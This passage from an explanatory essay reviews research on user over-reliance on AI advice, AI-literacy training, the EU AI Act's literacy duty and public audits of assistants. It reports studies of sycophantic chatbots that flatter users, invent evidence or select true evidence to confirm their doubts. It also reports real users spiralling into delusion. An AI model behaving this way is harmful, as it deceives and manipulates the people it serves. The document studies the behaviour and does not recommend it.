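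| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the original answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians who had looked at the source and thought it backed the AI were much more likely to follow the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the gap. Still, wrong answers may be hardest to resist when they come with a plausible link, even for experts.

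*Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that aids designed to make people stop and think can reduce reliance on bad advice, but that users rate them less favourably. A company that added one might therefore get lower approval ratings even though it had improved its users' decisions, as might a company whose assistant admits uncertainty.

Most of these experiments were also short. A user might read the first ten confidence scores carefully and stop noticing them by the hundredth, and it would take months of ordinary use to find out.

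### Learning from visible errors

Seeing an assistant fail changes users' behaviour more reliably than reading a warning that it might. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI tool to produce diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw it fail more often. Failures on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones, although an AI that fails at something easy might seem less competent.

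*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that when people learned the correct answer after each question, they adjusted within a few rounds how much they relied on a language model's advice to match its accuracy. The participants in the artificial market learned much less, perhaps because the pool of systems changed after every decision and they couldn't get to know any one of them.

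Both experiments showed people the errors, but real users often never learn whether an answer was right. Labels matter most in those cases because they can tell users what they won't learn from experience.

### Lessons in using AI

A short explanation of how chatbots work doesn't seem to be enough to help users tell good answers from bad ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave a randomly chosen group of final-year school pupils a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. This group and a control group then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The pupils followed 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce that rate. Pupils who had read it also ignored more of the correct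 recommendations.

General suspicion has mixed effects outside the classroom too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong and better when it was right.

Practice may work better than reading. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned why language models fail and practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they and other pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers supplied a question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important details.

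Among pupils who used a bad question, those from the workshop followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher scores. But the researchers had to assign whole classes according to the timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which they would need to do to catch a confident wrong answer to a well-phrased question.

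Training users can also change what the AI says, because their questions affect its answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught 60 people to write better prompts, including some lessons on sycophancy. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After the training, the assistant copied fewer of their mistaken rankings, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

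Longer training doesn't make people immune to bad AI advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice offered to half the physicians, who scored significantly lower than those offered sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

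Many courses are never tested this way. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for AI training for educators comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. In the French study, pupils' self-reported attitudes and habits didn't reliably predict how they dealt with the chatbot.

None of these trials let people choose between a cautious assistant and a confident one, so they can't show whether education changes which product people reward. Education might lead people to use all assistants less. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed magical to them.

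### The EU's literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act makes some AI education a legal duty for companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them in their work. The original version, which took effect in February 2025, required them to "ensure, to the best extent possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted by the compliance website Annexa.

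An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 relaxed this requirement. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. But they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, because the law requires no specific outcome (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new wording is a compromise between the Council, which represents the member states and wanted a purely voluntary provision, and the European Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive one.

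An employer might therefore comply by handing out a text like the one that Puppart and Aru tested, even if it had no effect on how staff used AI. The duty also stops at the workplace, so nobody has to teach private users, such as someone asking about a rash. It could help a company's staff notice when an assistant the company has bought makes things up, which might influence the next purchase, but business customers already had the best means of checking.

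### Public audits

Broadcasters have tried to reach users through the news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the results of a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 AI answers to questions about current events. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers overall and in 76% of Gemini's. The two organisations also released a toolkit, partly to improve media literacy. Newer models have since replaced those in the test.

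An audit that names products resembles an accuracy label more than a general warning, because it gives readers a reason to prefer one assistant to another. But readers have to come across the story, remember it and change a habit, whereas participants in the artificial market had the scores in front of them. The audit measured only the quality of the answers. Researchers could test whether it changed which assistants people used by comparing how many people left each one before and after the results came out.

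### Whether knowing about flattery protects users

A further difficulty with warnings about sycophancy is that a flattering assistant can mislead even people who know what it is doing. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who changes her mind exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she believes about its source.

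Suppose a user is trying to work out whether vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round of the conversation, she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one looks for evidence that supports what she just said, and may invent it.

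Forbidding chatbots from making up evidence doesn't solve the problem, because they can still choose which true evidence to present. If a chatbot has two pieces of evidence about vaccines, each with a 60% chance of pointing to safety, both will point to safety 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64% of cases, it can answer a user's doubt about vaccines with something true that counts against them. If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would give her such evidence 60% of the time. So a user who trusts the chatbot hears roughly what she would expect to hear if her doubts were correct. She becomes more doubtful, voices her doubts more often, and gets more evidence for them.

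Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. This happened half the time when the user was trusting and the chatbot was sycophantic in every round and could invent evidence. It happened less often when the chatbot had to be truthful, and much less often when the user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. But even with both protections, a moderately sycophantic chatbot led to false certainty more often than an impartial one.

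The informed user quickly recognised a chatbot that flattered her nearly all the time and could invent evidence, and stopped relying on it. Occasional flattery was harder to detect. Selected truths also misled her more easily than invented evidence did, probably because they leave fewer signs of flattery. Critics see the same weakness in standards that forbid only false statements.

The paper's title overstates the danger to an informed user. An ideal reasoner who understands how the chatbot behaves is well calibrated, so on average she should be wrong about at most 1% of the things she is 99% sure of. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

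Real people reason less well than the user in the model, and knowing about flattery doesn't always help them. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling into delusion.

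But real people have options that the model leaves out, such as asking someone else. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were bad. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or noticed that the answer changed when they reworded the question.

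Many of the forum users whom Noshin and colleagues studied changed how they used ChatGPT after noticing its flattery. They told it to challenge their reasoning, or asked neutral questions that didn't reveal the answer they hoped for. One user had learned to skip the compliments without reading them. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that experienced users discount flattery. But people who discuss flattery on a forum are probably more alert to it than most, and the study relied on users' own reports that these methods worked.

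Noticing flattery didn't always make people want less of it. By the researchers' rough count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 9% was negative. Some users dealing with trauma or loneliness said they valued the validation.

Many users went further and switched to another assistant, including one who praised Grok for calling an offensive joke rude. Losing customers gives a company a reason to make its assistant less flattering. But someone who instructs ChatGPT to be blunt gets a more honest assistant and stays, so the company faces less pressure to change the default for everyone else.
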